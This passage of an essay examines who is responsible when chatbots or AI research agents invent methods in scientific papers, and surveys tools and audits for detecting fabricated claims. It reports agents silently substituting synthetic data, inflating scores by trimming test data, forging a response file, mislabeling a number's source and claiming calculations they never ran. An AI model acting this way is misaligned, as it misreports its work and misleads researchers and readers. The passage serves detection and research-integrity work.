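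Journals do list authors who died before publication and so can't answer questions, but those authors were answerable when they did the work. They had reputations to lose, which gave readers some reason to believe them, and their surviving colleagues can usually say what they did. A model that isn't listed as an author may still deserve a mention. Readers benefit from knowing that a model wrote the analysis code, and Bronder's acknowledgement gives them that information without suggesting that anyone but him will answer for it.

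### Whether nobody is to blame

In a 2004 paper on machines that learn, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it may be unfair to blame anyone for some of what these machines do. Manufacturers and operators are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control its behaviour. They lose that control when a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns. If responsibility requires control, Matthias argued, neither the manufacturer nor the operator is responsible for the result, and the machine can't be responsible either. He called this a responsibility gap and concluded that society must either give up such machines or find a way to live with the gap.

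It can look as if no one is responsible for an invented method. The developer didn't know that the model would write a speed of 4,000 rpm in this draft, the researcher checked the draft carefully but missed the error, and the model can't be held to account.

But the developer didn't need to predict that particular figure. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose is to blame when it bites someone, even if he didn't know whom it would bite. Developers have known for years that their models fill gaps with plausible details, and they can foresee that some users will paste in incomplete notes. Matthias's argument is stronger for kinds of behaviour that nobody had seen before, and inventing details is no longer new.

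Other philosophers deny that the gap exists or that technology makes it inevitable. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility takes several forms, including having to answer for something, and that some of them still apply when blame in the strict sense doesn't. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a gap opens depends on the arrangements people choose. Her argument suits publishing particularly well because journals have already decided that whoever signs a paper must answer for all of it. Someone is therefore always responsible for correcting an invented method, even when nobody is to blame.

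If the researcher took real care and the developer did everything it reasonably could, nobody may be to blame for a false speed in a published methods section. The same is true when a careful technician misremembers a setting, and few people think this calls for a new theory of responsibility. Blame may seem harder to assign when an AI agent ran the entire study, since perhaps no person understood the analysis, but somebody still chose to sign a paper that no person had checked.

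### Less credit, the same blame

*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who use these tools can lose credit for good results without escaping blame for bad ones. People usually earn credit through skill or effort, and a user who types a short request may have supplied little of either. Blame doesn't depend on effort in the same way, because someone can deserve blame for carelessness.

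A researcher may get little credit from colleagues for a clear and accurate methods section that a chatbot wrote, but they will blame her for not checking it if it describes a rater who didn't exist. This may seem unfair to her, but the two judgements are consistent because she is responsible for checking the text even if she didn't write it.

The signer doesn't lose much credit when an AI drafts the methods section from notes. Readers admire a study because the authors blinded the scoring, and hardly at all because they described it well. The gap between credit and blame is larger when an agent has run the whole study. The signer may have contributed only the question, so she deserves modest credit, but she can be blamed for every procedure in the paper. Checking the agent's code and logs would reduce that risk and earn her some credit, because it takes skill and effort and benefits readers.

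### What the developer could have done

A developer meets the conditions for blame much better than its model does. The company controls the training, employs people who study hallucination, can respond to criticism, and can pay damages. It also affects far more papers than any author does. Suppose a chatbot invents a step in 200 of 1,000 drafts and authors catch 90% of them, so 20 reach print. If the developer halves the rate of invention and authors still catch 90%, only 10 do. But authors may check less carefully as the model improves. If they catch only 70% of the remaining 100, the number that reach print rises from the original 20 to 30. A developer that advertises greater accuracy should therefore expect its users to check less, and it shares the fault if it encourages them to.

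Training is the most obvious place to look for fault. If Kalai and colleagues are right that the usual tests reward guessing, a company that knowingly tunes its models to do well on those tests has some responsibility for the guesses. The extent of that responsibility is uncertain because experiments haven't yet separated the effects of training from other causes. The developer can reply that customers want finished drafts and would abandon a chatbot that stopped at every gap. That is a reasonable defence of filling the gap but a poor one for leaving the guess unmarked, since a label such as "typical value, please check" takes only a few seconds of the user's time.

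Warnings are a weaker remedy, and they protect the developer from complaints more than they protect readers from invented methods. Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but a researcher can't tell from it which sentences in the draft to distrust. The notice may even count against her in a misconduct case, as evidence that she knew of the risk.

### Published rules on honesty

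OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for situations that instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the five values include honesty and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and care includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Under the constitution, Claude should not tell even white lies, which is a stricter standard than most people's morals require.

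Applied to the assay, the two documents seem to imply the following.

| What the researcher asks for | Whom an unmarked invention would mislead | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| A methods section from incomplete notes | The researcher, and then her readers | Ask for the speed, leave a blank or label the guess |
| Typical values for the gaps, clearly marked | Nobody, because the values are marked | Supply them with the marks |
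| "Make this publishable" | The researcher or her readers, depending on what it adds | Improve the prose, and point out that the scoring wasn't blinded |
| An imaginary second rater for a journal paper | Only her readers | Decline, and offer to describe the single rater accurately |

The rules on honesty apply most directly when a user simply asks a chatbot to write up notes. A chatbot that invents a speed and doesn't say so has not been truthful about what it knows. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec also has the model ask for clarification where needed, and the speed is an obvious thing to ask about.

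When a researcher deliberately asks for a false method, it is harder to call the chatbot dishonest, because she knows there was only one rater and the chatbot isn't deceiving her. Under Anthropic's constitution, the honesty rules cover Claude's own sincere assertions, while helping someone else deceive is a question of harm. The harm here falls on readers, patients and rival researchers, which is reason enough to decline.

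OpenAI's document probably leads to the same answer, but less directly. As Mowshowitz observes, its five values often conflict. Faithfulness to the user's intent favours inventing the rater, while minimising harm and following professional norms count against it. Some of the Spec's principles are also "user-level", meaning that users can explicitly override them. The rule against lying was one of these in an earlier version, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A user can reasonably waive a rule that protects her, for instance by asking the model to bluff in a game. But she can't waive it for her readers, who haven't agreed to it, so the rules about harm have to protect them.

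Mowshowitz's main complaint about the update is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. A request to "make this publishable" is one such difficult case, because a model that assumes bad intent will annoy many honest people. The model can avoid this by improving the prose without changing the facts.

These documents describe aims, and models don't always meet them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The Fable 5 session shows at least one similar shortfall at Anthropic. Admitting these shortfalls is better than hiding them, but it doesn't excuse them.

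A company that has published a rule that its model should be truthful about its uncertainty can't easily claim later that marking guesses was never its job. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says the spec contains public commitments about what the company intends in training, so outsiders can criticise the company's choices as well as its model's output, though they can't easily verify what it intended. The same text describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. Because the company kept that judgement for itself, it is poorly placed to blame the model when things go wrong. But if critics judged companies only against their own published rules, a developer that published nothing would perversely look blameless.

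### When the developer's fault excuses the author

The developer's blame does not reduce the researcher's. Courts divide damages because the injured person should receive the money only once, but blame doesn't have to add up to 100%. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose and the pharmacist hands it over without looking, neither is less careless because of the other's mistake. Likewise, a researcher who submits an unread draft is just as careless whether the developer trained the model well or badly. If anything, she has more reason to check the draft when the model is known for inventing things.

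A researcher is less at fault if the developer wrongly gave her good reason to believe something false. Suppose the company had advertised that the chatbot never adds details missing from the user's files, and independent tests seemed to confirm it. A researcher who relied on this would have a decent excuse for failing to notice the invented centrifuge speed. She would have no excuse for leaving in the claim that two raters scored the images, because she knew that only one person had.

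A false statement about where a detail came from, such as Kimi's "literature correlation" label, can have the same effect. An author misled by such a label is less to blame than one who accepted a number with no stated source. How much less depends on whether she could have checked the label, for example by opening a paper or a page of her own notebook that it named.

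## How to show that a described method was carried out

An author who doubts a reference can search for its title, but the text contains nothing she can search for to check whether somebody spun her samples at 4,000 rpm. An author, editor or committee needs evidence from outside the text to find out whether a described step took place.

### Why references are easier to check

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched two large databases for each title, and this alone matched 95.1% of the references. Some references had failed to match even before chatbots existed, usually because of garbled titles or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier level. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

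Even reference checks can flag real citations as fabricated. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in AI survey papers were fabricated. The corrected version, which used the papers' source files, found about 0.14% in 50 surveys and attributed the earlier figure to how it had extracted and classified citations. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations after running an automated checker, but also reported a significant rate of false alarms. An author wrongly accused of fabricating a reference can clear herself quickly by producing the cited work, but if she is accused of inventing a second rater, she has to produce the rater or the scoring sheet.

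### What the paper alone can show

Readers can catch some impossible numbers from the paper alone. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible for the stated sample size. For example, the average of 48 whole-number scores has to be a multiple of 1/48.

A reader could test the chatbot's kappa of 0.87 in the same spirit. Suppose there were 48 images, each scored positive or negative, and the raters agreed on 45. If one rater marked 20 images positive and the other 21, they would agree on about 51% by chance:

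$$\kappa = \frac{0.9375 - 0.5104}{1 - 0.5104} \approx 0.87$$

The kappa is therefore possible, and the reader has learned nothing about whether the second rater existed.

Statistical detectors rely on subtler signs. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared tables from 1,012 human-written papers on language processing with tables from 976 papers that GPT-4o had written with invented results. The fabricated tables usually had convincing headings, but their digits were unusual relative to those headings, as measured by a language model. They also tended to have more repeated values and smoother progressions than real experiments produce.

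The researchers trained a classifier on these signs and set it to flag about 5% of human papers. In testing, it caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers but only 21.8% of papers by the newer GPT-5.2, and it wrongly flagged 5.4% of human papers in both tests. If 20 of 1,000 submissions contained tables invented by a model like GPT-5.2, the classifier would flag about four of those and about 53 of the 980 honest papers, so roughly 12 in 13 flagged papers would be honest. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using it to choose which papers to examine by hand, not as evidence of misconduct. Even a perfect classifier would be useless for the assay paper, because the 48 readings are real.

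Close reading doesn't solve the problem either. Fable 5 stated its unsupported claims about Sánchez's study as confidently as its accurate numbers. AI reviewers can also notice a wrong number without lowering their scores much. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) altered five numbers in each of 60 papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the text. More than 90% of the AI reviews quoted a wrong number, but scores fell by at most about three points out of 100.

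### What code and logs add

Ran and colleagues searched the wording of responses for false claims to have run a calculation and flagged 26. They confirmed ten as fabricated after experts compared each flagged response with the code that had actually run and its output.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much such records help an auditor. They ran two AI research agents on an invented puzzle task, which the models couldn't have seen in training. They then assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. The flaws were choosing easy test datasets, letting test data leak into training, picking a misleading measure of success, and reporting only the best of several attempts. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

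| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor's accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. With the files, it caught most of the flaws but still wrongly flagged nearly a third of the sound projects, far too many for a journal to reject papers based on its findings alone. Accuracy rose most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80.0%, which makes sense because a leak is visible in the code. But the researchers had planted some of the leaks themselves and edited the logs to match, which may have made those leaks easier to find.

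These four flaws are bad methods that somebody really used, not invented ones. But Luo and colleagues also found descriptions that hid what had happened. In one run, an agent replaced the supplied dataset with a synthetic one and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason, but its paper didn't mention the switch. The other agent scored 100% in two runs where the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the test items, so a valid score should have been about 80%. It had cut down or replaced the data. The researchers could spot this because they had set the ceiling, but an ordinary reader would have needed the files. The FARS audit by Tang and colleagues also depended on giving reviewers the code and logs.

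An agent can also forge a record, as Qwen did when it made up a response file. A log is therefore much better evidence if the software running the agent writes it, or if someone stores a copy before the agent starts writing the paper.

### Requiring a record before a claim enters the draft

VeriLoop is a system that checks an agent's claims against its files before approving the finished work. The agent enters each claim in a ledger, along with the measure and data it concerns. A claim counts as supported only after it passes seven checks, one of which confirms that the log exists, isn't empty, and hasn't changed since the agent registered it. Other programs trace reported decimals to logged ones, which can catch a loss reported as a gain. They also search the code for results typed in by hand and for fake data that a script substitutes when a file is missing. A separate language model reads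 the raw files for mistakes that fixed rules can't catch.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, tested the system on 16 finished projects, seven of them defective.

| Check | Defective projects blocked (of 7) | Sound projects wrongly blocked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 | 2 |
| Model auditor (Codex) | 7 | 0 |
| Both, blocking if either objects | 7 | 2 |

The count of five is generous. The developers could see these 16 projects when they finalised the rules, and in one of the five the rules flagged rescaled units, which they would have done even without the real error, a wrong total. The rules missed a script that divided by the wrong sample size and a conclusion that went beyond the data. On this small sample, the rules added only false alarms to what the Codex auditor found. But they cost almost nothing to run, so they could still serve as a first pass to direct the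 auditor's checks.

Five of the seven defects were planted, and every model auditor caught all five. The wrong divisor had occurred naturally, and Claude Sonnet missed it in all six attempts. Tests with planted errors, including some in the study by Luo and colleagues, may therefore make auditors look better than they are.

VeriLoop's developers then locked the rules and ran them on 21 unfamiliar tasks from SciIntegrity-Bench. The agent finished 18 and behaved properly in all of them, so the test showed that false alarms were rare (two among 289 numbers) but couldn't show how many inventions the rules would catch. In one of the 18, which used laboratory notes on nanoparticles, the program found no numbers to check. Its rule for untraced numbers covers only decimals with at least three places, so it would miss an invented 4,000 rpm or a kappa of 0.87. Some of the seven checks also rely on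 the agent's own report of what it did, such as how many times it repeated an experiment, so an agent that falsely declares ten runs can pass.

The system found real problems in other people's work. In three of seven showcase papers from the AI-Researcher system, it flagged 25 results that were missing from the logs or exceeded anything in them. One paper reported final training losses, but all five of its log files were empty. Empty logs don't prove that nobody ran the experiment, but they give the authors no evidence that it took place.

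PaperAnchor has the narrower job of checking numbers against the raw data. For each number, the agent writes a few lines of code to calculate it, and the system reruns that code whenever the number changes. The system uses a copy of the data made before the writing session, so the agent can't create a file and then cite it. Nguyen and Bagci tested it on 138 planted errors. Running the check automatically after each edit removed all of them, but when their main writing model could choose whether to run it, as many errors remained as with no check. An author who checks only the parts of a draft that look odd may well do little better, since invented steps seldom look odd.

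PaperAnchor would flag 4,000 rpm, because it requires a calculation for every number except small whole ones and no data file contains the speed. It would not flag "two blinded raters", because the phrase contains no digits.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong claim

Finding a reported number somewhere in the records isn't enough, because most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real values attached to the wrong claim. One paper reported an overhead of 1.57 for a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in the records was the time in seconds that a step had taken. Between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed a check that tested only whether the value occurred anywhere in the records.

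Their own checker compares the words around a number with the labels on the matching file entry. It then tries slightly different values to see whether a wrong number would have matched just as well. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims in the held-out test sample, and the annotators could trace an estimated 57% of the rest. An editor who treated every uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

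Agents misdescribed procedures in a similar way. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeat runs when there had been nine. A reader would need the log for that experiment to notice either discrepancy.

The assay researcher could make this mistake by hand. If she searches her notebook for "4,000 rpm" and finds it on a page about another experiment, she may feel reassured and leave the speed in. She should instead find the record of the run she is describing and look for the speed there.

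### Traces in the laboratory

No computer logs everything people do at a laboratory bench, so investigators have to reconstruct the work from the evidence it left. An invoice for an assay kit shows that the laboratory bought it, but not that anyone used it on these samples. A missing invoice can be stronger evidence, because the authors can't have used a kit that the laboratory never bought, borrowed or received.

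Instrument files are usually better evidence because a machine created them during the work. A plate reader's file with a date and sample numbers ties the 48 readings to a particular run. A program saved on the centrifuge shows only that someone stored that setting, but a dated run history could show that the machine used it that day. Records outside the authors' control are harder to invent, which is why the survey firm's denial weakened LaCour's account so much.

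The three procedural claims in the chatbot's draft would leave different traces.

| Evidence | 4,000 rpm | Two blinded raters | Grubbs' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished paper | Exposes only an impossible speed | Exposes only an impossible kappa | Shows nothing, unless the authors publish the readings |
| Data and analysis code | Show nothing | One set of scores suggests one rater | Show whether anyone ran the test and dropped readings |
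| Laboratory records | A dated run history gives the speed | A second scoring sheet and coded sample labels support the claim | Usually show nothing |
| People who did the work | May remember, perhaps wrongly | Know at once | Probably know |

Asking only for the data and code may be reasonable for an AI agent's paper, but it would not show a committee whether the centrifuge was used as described. A phone call would be more useful than any detector for checking whether the raters did the work.

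### Checking the assay draft sentence by sentence

The researcher can save herself work by giving the chatbot better material. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a longer overview of the research reduced its average hallucination score from 9.8 to 2.3 across 12 papers. The older Sonnet 4's score fell less, from 8.8 to 5.8. So she should paste in her notes, the protocol, the analysis file and the name of whoever did each step, and tell the chatbot to leave a blank wherever these don't contain the answer.

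She then splits the draft into separate claims, because a single sentence can hold several. "Two blinded raters scored the images with a kappa of 0.87" gives the number of raters, what they knew, and how well they agreed. Next to each claim she writes the notebook page, file or person that supports it. She has to open each source herself, since a chatbot can invent the label too, as Kimi did with its "literature correlation". She could ask another model to help, but shouldn't leave the decision to it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence as their annotators, and it accepted 19 of 47 misplaced numbers.

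| Claim in the draft | What she finds | What she writes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone centrifuged the samples | Her notes for that day | "We centrifuged the samples." |
| The speed was 4,000 rpm | Nothing in the notes or on the machine, and the technician can't remember | "Speed not recorded." |
| Two people scored the images | The rater says he worked alone | "One rater scored the images." |
| The raters were blinded | He knew which samples were treated | "He knew which samples had received the treatment." |
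| Kappa was 0.87 | Only one set of scores | Nothing; she deletes it |
| Grubbs' test determined which outliers to remove | No test in the analysis, and all 48 readings are there | "We did not test for outliers and analysed all 48 readings." |

The way she words her question may affect the technician's answer. If she asks "Was it 4,000 rpm?", he may say that it probably was, much as the researchers who ran the Chinese trials supposed that they had randomised their patients. If she asks "What speed did you use, and how do you know?", he can more easily say that he has no idea. If he remembers following the laboratory's protocol, she can report the protocol's speed and add that nobody recorded the speed of this run. Readers learn more from that than from "not recorded", and she has grounds for all of it.

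If he does find the speed, she should also ask which rotor he used. The force on a sample depends on its distance from the centre of the rotor, so 4,000 rpm gives about 1,800 times gravity at 10 centimetres and about 3,000 at 17. A reader with a different centrifuge could use the right speed and still subject the cells to a very different force.

A reviewer may complain that the centrifuge speed is missing. The researcher can't recover it, but she may be able to find out whether it matters by spinning a few spare samples at 3,000 and 5,000 rpm. If the readings barely change, she can report the test as a new experiment, and readers lose little. If the cells break open at 5,000 rpm, the missing speed is a serious problem, and she may have to repeat the assay.

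Checking every sentence in the draft won't reveal what the draft leaves out, so the researcher should also go through her notes and check that each step that affects the result appears in the paper. For example, if an AI agent swaps in a synthetic dataset and doesn't mention it, every sentence in its draft might still pass the check.

### What disclosure adds

She should then say what the chatbot did, for example: "A chatbot drafted this section from our laboratory notes. One author checked every procedural statement against the notes or with the person who did the work." Readers then know what the chatbot worked from and what sort of check to ask about. If she keeps the marked-up draft and the chat, she can also show an investigator where each sentence came from.

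But disclosure doesn't change the fact that there was no second rater. If she leaves the false sentence in, a reader who believes the blinding took place will still overestimate the chance that the treatment works.

The second sentence of her disclosure also describes a procedure, so it needs a source like any other procedure. A chatbot could easily add that sentence unprompted, because authors often write that they reviewed a model's output. If nobody reviewed the output, she has published another fabricated method.
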